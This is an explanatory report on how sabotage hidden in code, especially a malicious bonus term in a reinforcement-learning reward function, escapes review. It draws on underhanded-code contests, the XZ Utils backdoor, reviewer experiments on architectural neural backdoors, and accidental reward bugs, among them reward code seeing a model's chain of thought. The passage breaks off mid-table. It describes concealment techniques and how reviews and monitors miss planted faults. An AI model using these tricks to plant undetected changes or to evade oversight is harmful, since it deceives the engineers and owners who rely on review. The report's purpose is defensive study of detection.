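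The warhead program resembles reward code in its length, its thresholds and its dependence on measurements that few readers could interpret without help. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that no standards exist for writing or reviewing arms-control code. The warhead fault can stay dormant until a real inspection, but a hidden bonus must already act during training, which helps the owner of a controller.

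### Wheeler's measurement

Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, tried to measure whether simple precautions catch such programs, and found no evidence that anyone had done so before. He took 40 entries from the Obfuscated V Contest, two of them his own, and located the lines that did the damage. In 25 of the 40, the fault was one of five recurring kinds:

| Kind of fault | Entries | Check that reveals it | In Python |
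|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing outside the memory set aside for the data | 5 | A tool that watches memory while the program runs | Rare, since Python checks most of these limits itself |
| A macro (a text substitution made before compiling) that changes what a line means | 9 | A rule that allows macros only where nothing else will do | Python has no macros |
| Look-alike characters, such as the letter l and the digit 1 | 7 | A ban on names that a reader could mistake for a digit | Possible |
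| Working code that looks like part of a comment | 2 | Syntax colouring and forced reformatting | Possible, but harder |
| An assignment where the program needs a comparison | 2 | Compiler warnings | Python rejects the usual form |

*Forced reformatting* means that a tool lays out all code in one standard style before anyone reads it, so an author can't mislead with spacing or line breaks. *Compiler warnings* flag legal but dubious code, such as a variable that reuses the name of another one nearby. Wheeler assessed five countermeasures: the memory tool, the macro rule, the ban on confusable names, the measures against false comments and the compiler warnings.

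Of the 40 entries, 30 (75%) were caught by at least one of them. The compiler should have warned about another, whose indentation misled the reader about which lines belonged to a loop, but a compiler bug, which Wheeler reported, prevented the warning. He judged that six others would still make a reviewer suspicious. One of these was his own program, which contained a near-duplicate of its counting code for use on election day. Tests that run every line would have exposed it.

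That leaves three entries, or 7.5%, that were neither caught nor suspicious. In one, a loop that appears to initialise a whole array covers only part of it. Another converts a list of numbers to the wrong type. The third tests for the same letter twice where it should test for two different ones. Wheeler suggests a new automatic warning for each, which would flag loops that initialise only part of an array, conversions the programmer has not marked as intended, and conditions that repeat the same test.

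His entry-by-entry results also show that fooling a reader and fooling a tool take different skills. He rated 25 of the 40 programs as not suspicious to a human reader. The countermeasures caught 21 of those 25, compared with 9 of the 15 that looked suspicious. Compiler warnings flagged both of the contest's winners, which had scored 7.0 and 7.3 out of 10. The three programs that escaped everything had scored 5.3, 4.3 and 3.7.

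The three programs that escaped detection and the one with misleading indentation all cheated every day of the year, and Wheeler notes that good tests could expose any program of that type. In theory, then, tests, tools and an alert reader would together catch all 40.

### How much the 75% is worth

Wheeler chose the countermeasures after studying the entries, so they naturally fit them. He acknowledges this and claims only to have shown that a few simple measures can often catch underhanded code.

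Much of the result also rests on his judgement. Compiler warnings, which caught 15 entries, were the only countermeasure he ran on every entry. He didn't have time to run the memory tool on every program, so he estimated its results from how it works. The check for confusable names was a hypothetical tool, and the macro rule needs a reviewer to enforce it.

The compiler also had an unfair advantage. Horn's rules named compilers available in 2004, but Wheeler used a 2019 version, so the entrants faced warnings that did not exist when they wrote their programs. A saboteur today can run the current tools before submitting anything and revise the code until they give no warnings. In the 2007 Underhanded C Contest, for example, all the winning entries got past compiler warnings and looked harmless under syntax colouring. Wheeler's answer is to publish some countermeasures and keep the details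 of others private, so that an attacker can't test code against all of them.

Wheeler himself decided which programs looked suspicious, knowing that all of them were malicious, whereas the experiments on human code review used blind reviewers. His study included no honest programs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. That rate could be high, because many of the entries triggered correct warnings about ordinary errors unrelated to the sabotage. Wheeler excluded these warnings from his count because a developer could fix all of those errors and leave the malicious line in place.

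Knowing that a program is malicious doesn't guarantee finding the fault. For four of the published entries, Wheeler found that the organisers' explanation was wrong, misleading or not backed by the code. The organisers attributed one fault to a swap of the letter O for a zero, but the damage came from an arithmetic operator that sent every vote to the first two rows of a table. For another entry, they described a trick that did not appear in the program. That program seemed to count correctly, so Wheeler dropped it, leaving 40 entries.

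He found that the faults became easier to spot with practice. The entries ran roughly from hardest to easiest, which may explain some of the improvement, but he thinks that training reviewers on real samples could make them much more likely to catch faults.

### From C to reward code

Sixteen of the 25 recurring faults depend on memory errors, macros or misplaced assignments, which are rare or impossible in Python. An engineer who writes rewards in Python therefore gets some of Wheeler's protection automatically. But a safer language doesn't solve the problem. In *Hack-a-Vote*, Price, Rudys and colleagues (2004) found that faults were easy to plant in a voting program of about 2,000 lines of Java and hard to find in an audit.

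A few tricks carry over to Python. Many entrants in the first Solidity contest gave a variable the same name as something built into the language, and Solidity's developers had to extend the compiler's warnings. Python also permits this, and style checkers flag it. Wheeler also describes a Python example that relies on a symbol that starts a comment in several other languages but not in Python. He overlooked the difference even though his editor showed it in colour, so he recommends requiring comments to be on their own lines.

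Honest-looking comments may be the bigger problem for reward code. Wheeler quotes the organiser of a JavaScript contest, who admitted that he tends to skip code with a good comment above it. A reviewer can guard against this by reading a reward term with its comments hidden, working out what behaviour it rewards, and only then comparing that with the comments.

None of the five countermeasures would catch the extra term in the hot-water tank's reward code. The term is legal Python with sensible names and tidy indentation, and it does what it appears to do. A compiler has no information about which temperature the owner wants. The countermeasures would also miss a penalty with a plus sign where a minus belongs, because both signs are legal. Finding that error takes a test that the penalty is never positive.

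In one entry to the 2014 Underhanded C Contest, the comments stated openly that the surveillance software also saved the user's profile picture. The user could host that picture at a web address they controlled, and the download would then alert them to the surveillance. Craver (2015), in *2014 Winners*, recalls staring at the very short, readable program without finding the bug. To find it, a reviewer had to ask what the user would be able to see, which checking the code line by line would not have shown.

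The Underhanded Crypto Contest, which ran from 2014 to 2018, is the better comparison for reward code. *Underhanded Crypto* (ianG, 2014), a mailing-list post, quotes the contest's rules, which invite designs for encryption systems that look secure to experts but have a subtle weakness. According to Wheeler, many of the winners exploited highly technical weaknesses in the cryptography itself, which his countermeasures were not meant to address. He concludes that specialists have to review code in such fields in depth. The simple checks still help, because they save reviewers from hunting for look-alike letters and leave more time to examine what the program does.

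For a reward function, the specialist is someone who knows both the plant and how reinforcement learning responds to a reward. A general programmer who reads the tank's bonus sees a small number beside a temperature, but a specialist would check whether that number is larger than the cost of the extra heat.

Cryptographers also have a long-standing problem with numbers that nobody can explain. One participant on the mailing list objected that a contestant could take constants from an obscure foreign standard and the organisers would have no way to check them. Taylor, in *Underhanded Crypto*, replied for the organisers that if they couldn't verify a number, perhaps nobody could in practice, which might make it a good basis for an entry. A reviewer would have much the same difficulty checking an unexplained reward weight.

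The remedy is to make the author state a reason that someone else can test. Anyone with a calculator can confirm Khan and colleagues' reason for their immersion-heater weights, for example. If whoever wrote the tank's bonus had to write down what b is for and how they chose it, they would have to admit that it rewards hotter water or give a false reason, which would turn the term into a logic error.

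### Two attempts on real software

In 2003 someone tried to add a two-line backdoor to Linux. It looked like a routine check that refuses a request from the system administrator, but it used an assignment in place of a comparison, so it gave a program administrator rights instead of testing whether the program had them.

Wysopal and Eng report in *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* that the maintainers removed the lines before any user received them, partly because the attacker had edited a copy of the code directly instead of submitting the change in the usual way. The change had no record of approval, which gave the maintainers a reason to look at it. To find such a line by its content, Wysopal and Eng propose scanning for every assignment inside a condition and checking each one manually. They also point out that most security reviews look for accidental weaknesses, not backdoors.

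The attack on XZ Utils, a compression package found on most Linux systems, took far more patience. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on the project and became one of its maintainers. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could give an attacker control of a machine through its remote-login service. The malicious program was hidden in files that appeared to be test data, and the script that activated it was in the release archives but not in the public repository. Someone who read every change to the source code would not have seen the backdoor in readable form.

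Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the XZ Utils backdoor in March 2024, about five weeks after the first affected release. He was measuring the speed of something else when he noticed that remote logins took roughly half a second longer than they should and used too much processor time. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, and Linux distributions withdrew the affected versions, which had mostly reached only their test editions.

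The Linux maintainers first noticed a change that lacked approval, and Freund first noticed a slow machine. Neither discovery began with a reviewer reading the malicious lines and understanding them. Attempts that nobody noticed are missing from the record, so these two cases can't be used to estimate how often attempts are caught. Reading does sometimes expose malicious code when people have access to the source. Wysopal and Eng describe a username and password built into the InterBase database that went undetected for seven years and were discovered shortly after the source code became public.

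Both discoveries suggest checks that a controller's owner can copy. To catch a change that bypasses approval, the training system can compare a digital fingerprint of the reward file it loads with that of the version reviewers accepted. An insider like Jia Tan could still submit a bonus through the proper route and get it approved. The equivalent of Freund's slow logins would then be a change in the tank's energy use, which someone can notice only if they measure it and know what it was before.

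## What human reviewers catch

Unlike contest judges, engineers who review a colleague's change usually assume that it isn't malicious. In code review experiments, researchers plant a fault and measure the detection rate, which is the share of reviewers who report the fault without having been told about it. None of these experiments used a reward function, and some planted ordinary mistakes instead of sabotage. The reviewers worked without AI help, unlike some of the auditors in Auditing Sabotage Bench.

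### Security faults and the effect of asking

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a 160-line Java change that let new users register for a web service. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities in it. The code wrote private account details to a log file whenever a registration failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

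A control group received no special instructions. The researchers told the other reviewers that they were interested in security problems, and also gave some of them a checklist. One version had 22 questions about web security, and the other had seven, all relevant to this change. Both included questions that pointed towards the planted faults.

| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the leaking log | Found MD5 |
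|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Request to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Request and 22-question checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Request and seven-question checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.) In the control group, eight people found one fault each and nobody found both.

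The request raised the share of faults found from 12% in the control group to 54% in the other groups combined. That is about four and a half times as high, a very large effect for a measure that takes almost no effort. According to the paper's abstract, the request made detection eight times as probable, but eight is the ratio of the odds, where the odds are faults found divided by faults missed. The control group found 8 faults and missed 58, while the other groups found 127 and missed 107, so the odds rose from 0.14 to 1.19.

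The checklists made no measurable difference. Groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a modest gain, but even with the seven-question version, 13 of 41 reviewers missed MD5 and 22 missed the leaking log. A few participants read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it. Others didn't know the answer. One had looked at MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice.

In the control group, people who missed MD5 mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or said they had focused on something other than security. Three thought finding such a fault wasn't their job, and one assumed somebody else would do a separate security assessment. The only person who found the leaking log without being asked works at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this kind of leak.

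Everyday review probably resembles the control group. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security when they described what they look for. In the Chromium browser project, about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws, according to an older study that Braz and colleagues cite in their earlier work.

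Reviewers are also unreliable when asked to look for security flaws. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, had people review web software specifically for security and found the reviews fairly ineffective. They concluded that manual review can be expensive and impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several reviewers.

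### A number that nobody checked

An earlier experiment comes closer to reward code because one of the faults it tested involved a number. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) showed 146 people a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. In the version that 80 of them reviewed, the program inserted a user's text directly into a database command. This fault, SQL injection, is well known, and many programmers recognise it on sight. The other 66 reviewed a version that accepted a number from the user without checking its range, so a negative value gave the user an undeserved benefit. Both faults come from trusting the user's input and have much the same fix.

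On a first reading, 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. (The paper's text gives 18% for the second figure, which doesn't match its counts.) The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another seven found the unchecked number, bringing the totals to 65 of 80 (81%) and 21 of 66 (32%).

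Unlike SQL injection, the unchecked number has no recognisable pattern, so a reviewer had to imagine somebody entering −5 and follow the value through the calculation. The extra term in the hot-water tank's reward requires the same work, because it looks harmless until somebody calculates the total reward with the water at 64 °C.

Braz and colleagues also planted an ordinary logic bug in the same change, and 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found it on the first reading. Eight people who missed the vulnerability even after the warning said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for it, so reviewers have reason to keep reading after they find one problem.

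Participants who frequently reviewed code did better, as did those who said they think about vulnerabilities when they write code. Years of professional experience made no significant difference. Every version that participants reviewed in this experiment and the one with checklists contained vulnerabilities, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from either.

### Planted faults in machine-learning code

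Machine-learning code is harder to judge than the code for a holiday planner, since even experts often can't explain why a working design works. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice sabotage in a model definition, the file that specifies a neural network's structure. Their planted code changes the network's answer only when the input contains a particular pattern. Retraining doesn't remove such a backdoor, because it is part of the network's structure rather than the values the network learns.

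Eleven people from a university computer science department took part, about half of them undergraduates and most of the rest doctoral students. They first compared pairs of model definitions without knowing about backdoors, with a minute to read each file before saying which they preferred. In 36 comparisons between a tampered file and a clean one, they chose the tampered file 12 times. They gave reasons such as simplicity, coding style and familiarity. They rarely remarked on the planted code, and when they did, they quickly dismissed it. Twelve is fewer than the 18 expected by chance, but the two files in a pair defined different networks, so the choices mostly reflect which network people liked.

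The researchers then explained what a backdoor is and gave participants two minutes per file to point out anything suspicious. Participants identified the backdoor in 11 of 30 viewings of tampered files (37%), and were unsure in about half of those cases. The 11 is the sum of the paper's results for individual networks, but the printed total is 10, and the text gives 10 out of 55, where the 55 includes 25 viewings of clean files.

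Participants' success varied widely across the six tampered networks. They found the backdoor in eight of 11 viewings of two networks, but in only three of 19 viewings of the other four. One of those four relied on look-alike letters from other alphabets. Only one of its six viewers identified the fault, even though the code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters. A rule that automatically rejects such characters would have caught it every time.

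Participants also suspected something in 10 of the 25 viewings of clean files, a false-alarm rate of 40%. The 37% counts only people who pointed to the right place, so the two rates are not directly comparable. In more than half of the viewings of tampered files, participants suspected a harmless part of the file.

Langford and colleagues warn that their sample is too small for statistical inference and ask readers to treat the results as anecdotal. Participants talked with an interviewer while they read, which may have influenced them. The researchers had also designed the backdoors to be hard to find.

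In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) followed the same procedure with models that process both images and text. Their 14 participants were ten doctoral students, a master's student and three people from industry. Each received clean and tampered versions of two models, four files in total. The planted code made up 1 to 1.5% of a tampered file and matched the style of the surrounding code. The search was easier than a real audit because the researchers had already picked out the relevant files.

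Participants spent the first 15 minutes choosing which version of each model they preferred. Nobody raised a security concern, and they chose the tampered version in 18 of 28 cases. Both files in a pair defined the same model, so this is a fairer comparison than the one between different networks. Participants cited coding style, how modular the code seemed and what looked like added features.

The researchers then told the participants that there might be a backdoor, described roughly how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One of the 14 participants identified it, in only one of the two models, which is one success in 28 opportunities. Several others marked harmless code. Five minutes isn't long for four files, and Briglia and colleagues also treat their result as qualitative evidence. The planted faults differed too much to conclude that these reviewers were worse than Langford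 and colleagues' students.

Langford and colleagues also tried two free chatbots on their six tampered files in January 2024. GPT-3.5 missed almost everything. It noticed the look-alike letters once, but described them as a possible typing error. When the researchers asked whether anything looked suspicious, it listed five to ten harmless components in every file, including two clean ones. Google's Bard explicitly identified half of the backdoors when asked the same question, and generally did better than the human participants. Both chatbots are obsolete, and their results don't indicate what a current AI monitor would catch.

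### What draws a reviewer's attention

Reviewers mostly find the kind of problem they are looking for. One participant in the holiday-planner experiment first read the code for good programming practice and looked for security flaws only after the warning. The warning may narrow attention as well as redirect it, since nobody reported the ordinary bug on a second look. A request to check a reward function "for security" could therefore lead a reviewer to look for problems with passwords, file access and unchecked inputs, none of which the tank's bonus involves.

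Reviewers also give code the benefit of the doubt. One person who missed MD5 had expected another part of the software to let the owner change it. This kind of assumption is easy to make about reward code, because the discount factor, the simulator and the physical limits are often in other files. A reviewer who sees a bonus for water above 63 °C may suppose that some other component keeps the tank from staying that hot.

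In both studies of machine-learning code, style influenced people's judgments more than it should have. They preferred files that were readable and resembled code they knew. A saboteur can write readable code as easily as an honest engineer can, so tidy reward terms need as much scrutiny as messy ones.

Participants were often suspicious of code just because it was unfamiliar. Langford and colleagues attribute 11 of the false suspicions to techniques that the participant didn't know. The most common false alarm was routine code that downloads previously trained values from a web address. The next most common was a few lines that rescale the colours of an image with hard-coded numbers such as 0.485. Both were harmless, but an attacker could exploit either place, so the suspicion was reasonable.

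Programmers call such constants *magic numbers* when the code doesn't explain where they come from. Langford and colleagues report that participants often suspected them, but the evidence is weak because the breakdown lists only three such cases. They argue more convincingly that people will learn to dismiss warnings about magic numbers because machine-learning code contains so many of them.

### Code that carries an AI label

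Reviewers may read a reward function written by an AI system such as Eureka differently from one written by a colleague. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but some passages carried a label saying that an AI tool had generated them, along with the prompt supposedly used. Some participants saw a passage with its label and others saw it without, so the researchers could isolate the effect of believing that an AI wrote it.

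Participants looked longer at labelled code. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage, but there was no meaningful difference on very short passages. Their eyes still moved across the code in jumps of the same length, whereas shorter jumps would have been a sign of closer, line-by-line reading. Many participants believed they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings show only that they spent more time on it. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

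In interviews, 12 of the 32 participants said they apply different criteria to AI-written code. People who trusted AI tended to look for untidy or inconsistent code, and people who distrusted it looked for logical errors. A hidden bonus can be tidy and free of logical errors, so it could pass either kind of review.

Seven participants took a more useful approach, treating the prompt as a specification and looking back and forth between it and the code. Suppose the prompt for the tank asks for a reward that keeps the water between 58 and 65 °C with as little energy as possible. A term that rewards water above 63 °C contradicts that request, so it is a logic error. If somebody asked the model for the bonus, reviewers can read the request in the prompt. Khojah and colleagues recommend that development tools store prompts alongside the code. To help catch a malicious bonus, the tools should record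 prompts automatically, since an author could otherwise supply a harmless one afterwards.

The interviews also suggest that human authors get more benefit of the doubt than AI. One game developer said that when a person writes strangely complex code, "there's probably a reason behind it", whereas the same code from an AI stands out immediately. Some participants admitted reviewing changes from senior or familiar colleagues less thoroughly, which a trusted insider like Jia Tan in the XZ Utils case could exploit. Hiding the author's name during review would remove some of that advantage, although colleagues in a small team may recognise each other's code.

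All of these experiments put the code in front of a person, but in open-source projects there is often no record that a person reviewed it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI tools, and 16% showed some human participation.

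In projects that received both AI-written and human-written proposals, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the others. The lower overall figure for AI-written code therefore seems to reflect which projects receive it, rather than people accepting it without review. The type of participation did differ. About 26% of human comments on AI-written proposals were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% for human-written proposals.

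The records can understate or overstate human review. They don't show when a maintainer reads a change carefully and approves it without a comment, but a remark as short as "lgtm" (looks good to me) counts as review. Some of the unreviewed proposals may also never have been merged into the projects. A company that runs heating plants or power grids may have stricter rules than a volunteer project, but a review step in a project's procedure doesn't guarantee that a person read the reward function.

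### Unexplained constants in reward code

A reward function is much shorter than the files in these experiments. The reviewer of the tank's reward would see two new lines and would almost certainly read them. Many participants who missed a fault said they had overlooked it, which is much less likely with a two-line change. The greater danger is that a reviewer reads the term, understands what it does and accepts it.

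Among the planted faults, MD5 is the closest match to the malicious bonus. Its name was visible on one line, the program worked, and reviewers needed outside knowledge to recognize the problem. Without a request to consider security, 79% of reviewers let it pass, and with the request alone, 39% still did. But MD5's weakness is public knowledge, and at least one participant looked it up during the review. A reviewer can't look up whether b = 0.21 is too much for a particular water tank and has to do the arithmetic.

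Reviewers wouldn't close that gap by being suspicious of unexplained constants. The tank's honest reward already contains 58, 65 and 10, and its author might be able to justify all three or none of them. A reviewer who rejects every unexplained constant would catch the bonus but also reject nearly every honest reward function. Someone who reads reward code every week has probably learned to accept such constants, and would accept the bonus too.

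A more useful question would be what the controller would do differently without the new term. Without the tank's bonus, the water would be cooler and the energy bill lower, which is hard to present as a reason for keeping the bonus. No experiment has tested this question on reviewers, but a plain request had a large effect in *Less is More*, which is a reason to expect some benefit. Because the checklists did poorly, one good question seems a better choice than twenty.

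The most relevant results for an ordinary review without that question are the detection rates of 3% and 21% for the two faults in the registration code and 21% for the unchecked number, and the finding that none of 14 people noticed tampered model code. Reviewers would probably catch a hidden bonus presented as a design choice about as rarely, so an owner should expect a single ordinary review to miss it at least four times out of five. That estimate could be too pessimistic, because most participants were reading unfamiliar code for a stranger, while a plant's own engineers know what the machine is supposed to do and have to work with the result. It could also be too optimistic, because a participant in an experiment has more reason to expect a problem than an engineer approving a colleague's change.

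When reviewers were told what kind of problem to look for, detection rates ranged from 4% to 68%, depending on the fault and the reviewer's knowledge. For reward code, the choice of reviewer may matter as much as the instruction, which is another reason to use a specialist who knows the plant. A bonus that contradicts its own comment is easier for any reviewer to catch. It resembles the ordinary logic bug in the holiday planner, which about half of the reviewers found without any warning.

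## How long accidental reward errors have gone unnoticed

A code review experiment ends when the participant gives a verdict, but in a real project a wrong reward can stay in use for months or years, during which engineers, users and automated tests have chances to notice it. Accidental errors in reward code go through the same checks as a hidden bonus would, and several developers have published accounts of their own.

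### A sign error that lasted one night

In 2019 OpenAI trained a language model to continue passages of fiction in a happy tone. Ziegler and colleagues describe the work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). People picked the best of several continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its prediction r served as the reward. A penalty, the *KL divergence*, kept the trained model's output close to ordinary text. With a weight β on the penalty, training was supposed to maximise

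r − β × KL

Then somebody reorganised the code and accidentally flipped the sign of the whole reward expression. The same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty separately, so the penalty's two flips cancelled and training maximised −r − β × KL. Without the second flip, training would have maximised −r + β × KL, which favours text as far from ordinary language as possible and would normally produce gibberish. Instead, the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Raters had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent.

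The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after training had finished. The raters were best placed to see it but had no way to act on it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that letting any rater halt the training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line, could have prevented this.

A subtler problem in the same project lasted longer. For a summarising task, the instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters were not judging the quality the researchers intended, perhaps because copying is quick to check, and admitted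 that they had failed to detect and penalise it. The model looked excellent by the project's main measure. The sabotaged water tank also looks good by its logged reward, which is slightly better than that of an honest run.

### Simulated robots with wrong rewards for years

Gym and its successor Gymnasium, which the Farama Foundation maintains, are free libraries of standard tasks for testing learning algorithms. In some of the best-known tasks, a simulated robot must walk or run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. According to the foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, these tasks date from 2016 and have appeared in hundreds if not thousands of academic papers. Few reward functions have probably had more potential readers, since the code is public and each function has only a handful of terms.

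Version 5 of the tasks, which Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* date to 8 October 2024, corrected several errors in those terms. The reward for the two-legged Humanoid robot, for example, has four parts:

healthy reward + forward reward − control cost − contact cost

The healthy reward is a fixed 5 points for every step on which the robot is upright. Earlier versions also added it when the robot had fallen. By default, an attempt ends when the robot falls, so the mistake added only 5 points per fall, while a robot that stays up for the full 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points from the healthy reward. A difference that small would be hard to spot in the final scores. But the Farama Foundation reports faster learning since the correction, so the mistake did have an effect.

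Whether such a reward is an error is a matter of judgment. In CartPole, another standard task, the controller balances a pole and by default earns a point on the step that ends the attempt. The maintainers kept this default in the same release that corrected the walking robots, but added an option to switch it off. They treated much the same pattern as a logic error in the walking robots and as a design choice in CartPole.

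The contact cost, which penalises the robot for hitting things too hard, disappeared twice. A newer version of the simulator caused the first disappearance. In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a user called pratikac pointed out that 84 of the 111 numbers describing the four-legged Ant robot were always zero. Those 84 numbers were the contact forces, which should not all be zero when a robot is standing on the ground. Other users replied that Humanoid had the same problem and that the reward therefore differed between simulator versions. A maintainer proposed going back to the older simulator.

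A reviewer of changes to the reward function could not have caught this, because the penalty can disappear without any edit to the line that computes it. Even people who saw the zeros did not always connect them with the reward. In a second GitHub thread, *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, a user asked why most of the measurements were zero, and a maintainer closed the question in favour of an older one. A commenter then objected that contact forces are part of the reward.

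The contact cost disappeared a second time in version 4 of the tasks, released in 2022, and stayed at 0 until version 5, about two years later. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, the official description of the task, calls this a bug in one place and says in another that version 4 removed the term.

A missing penalty doesn't stop a robot from learning to walk, and it may make the task easier. Researchers who used these tasks mostly wanted to know which learning algorithm scores higher, and an error shared by all the algorithms could leave that comparison valid. One user in pratikac's thread asked whether published results on the affected tasks could still be trusted. Another answered that comparisons within one simulator version should be as valid as before, but that comparisons across versions were pointless. The first user replied that an algorithm might win under one version and lose under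 the other. A valid comparison wouldn't reassure a plant owner, who cares about what the controller does, not how it ranks.

Some of the faults were in the records that a careful owner would check. The library reports individual reward terms alongside the total, but before version 5 the control cost entry sometimes held the contact cost instead, and sometimes left out the weight. The two-legged Walker2D robot had no such entries until version 5, according to Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*. Logging each term separately is still worthwhile, but somebody has to confirm that the logged terms add up to the reward used in training.

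The written description of a reward can also be wrong. The Humanoid page defines the forward reward as 1.25 times the distance moved divided by the time between actions. It gives the simulator's basic time unit as 0.001 but uses 0.003 in the calculation, so anyone relying on the first number would expect a forward reward three times too large. The page also gives the contact cost a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and an upper limit of 10. Its formula applies the limit before the weight, so the penalty could never exceed 0.000005 per step, which is negligible. Its table of settings describes the limit as applying to the contact cost itself, which would allow a penalty of 10, two million times larger. Whichever way the code worked, a reviewer who compared it with this page would find a mismatch.

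Two other faults in these libraries show how easily a reader can miss an error that takes no mathematics to spot. In versions 2, 3 and 4 of Walker2D, the left foot had a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. These values are part of the robot's model, not its reward, but they should obviously match, and they differed from 2018 until 2024. In AntMaze, the Ant robot has to reach a goal in a maze, and one mode sets a new goal after each success. In that mode, the program performed two correct steps in the wrong order. It moved the goal before calculating the reward, so it compared the robot's position with the next goal instead of the one the robot had just reached. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for a companion library record the correction in September 2023.

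### Goblins in ChatGPT

The clearest account of an unintended bonus is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026). ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained its models to adopt by rewarding playful, nerdy answers. According to OpenAI, this reward also favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, and a serious search for the cause began only with GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed many more references to creatures.

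The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with that personality as without it. OpenAI then compared the rewards for training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for other answers to the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the personality reward was higher for answers that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward signal, roughly four months after the first clear sign of the problem.

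By then the habit had spread. The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was active, but goblins also became more common without it, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks that training on the models' own answers reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the same habit even though it never offered the personality. Deleting a bad reward term doesn't repair a controller already trained on it, or a later one trained on the first controller's records.

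OpenAI says such bugs usually show up as a drop in a test score or a jump in a training measurement, but neither happened in this case. People noticed the goblins because they are funny and because ChatGPT has an enormous number of users. A water tank that runs four degrees too hot would be easier to miss, since it attracts less attention and perhaps only one household or building manager could notice it.

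### Reward code that could see the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers try to prevent that text from affecting the reward. If it did, training could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but hides what its answer is really based on.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way the final Mythos Preview model reasons.

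Anthropic inspects its training tasks beforehand for rewards that a model could exploit or that don't match the instructions. It has found and corrected many problems this way, but it has not measured how well the process works, and it knows that some faulty tasks got through. This is useful for plant owners to know, because few of them will have more people or better tools for this job than a leading AI company.

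Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic should have caught the error much sooner. The error was at least the second independent incident of its kind. An earlier one exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks for this mistake.

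It also estimates that one person could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, for instance by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one, and 36 examples would give a 95% chance. In the earlier incident, which affected 0.01% of episodes, a sample of 100 would include an affected episode only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance would take around 30,000 examples. Redwood points out that the reader also has to know that the reasoning should not be there. Somebody who hadn't been told this would probably think the transcript was normal.

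OpenAI made a similar mistake when it accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI investigated the effects and concluded they were unlikely to be substantial. The reviewer thought the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

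### What exposed the errors

| Error | How long it lasted | Who could have seen it | What exposed it |
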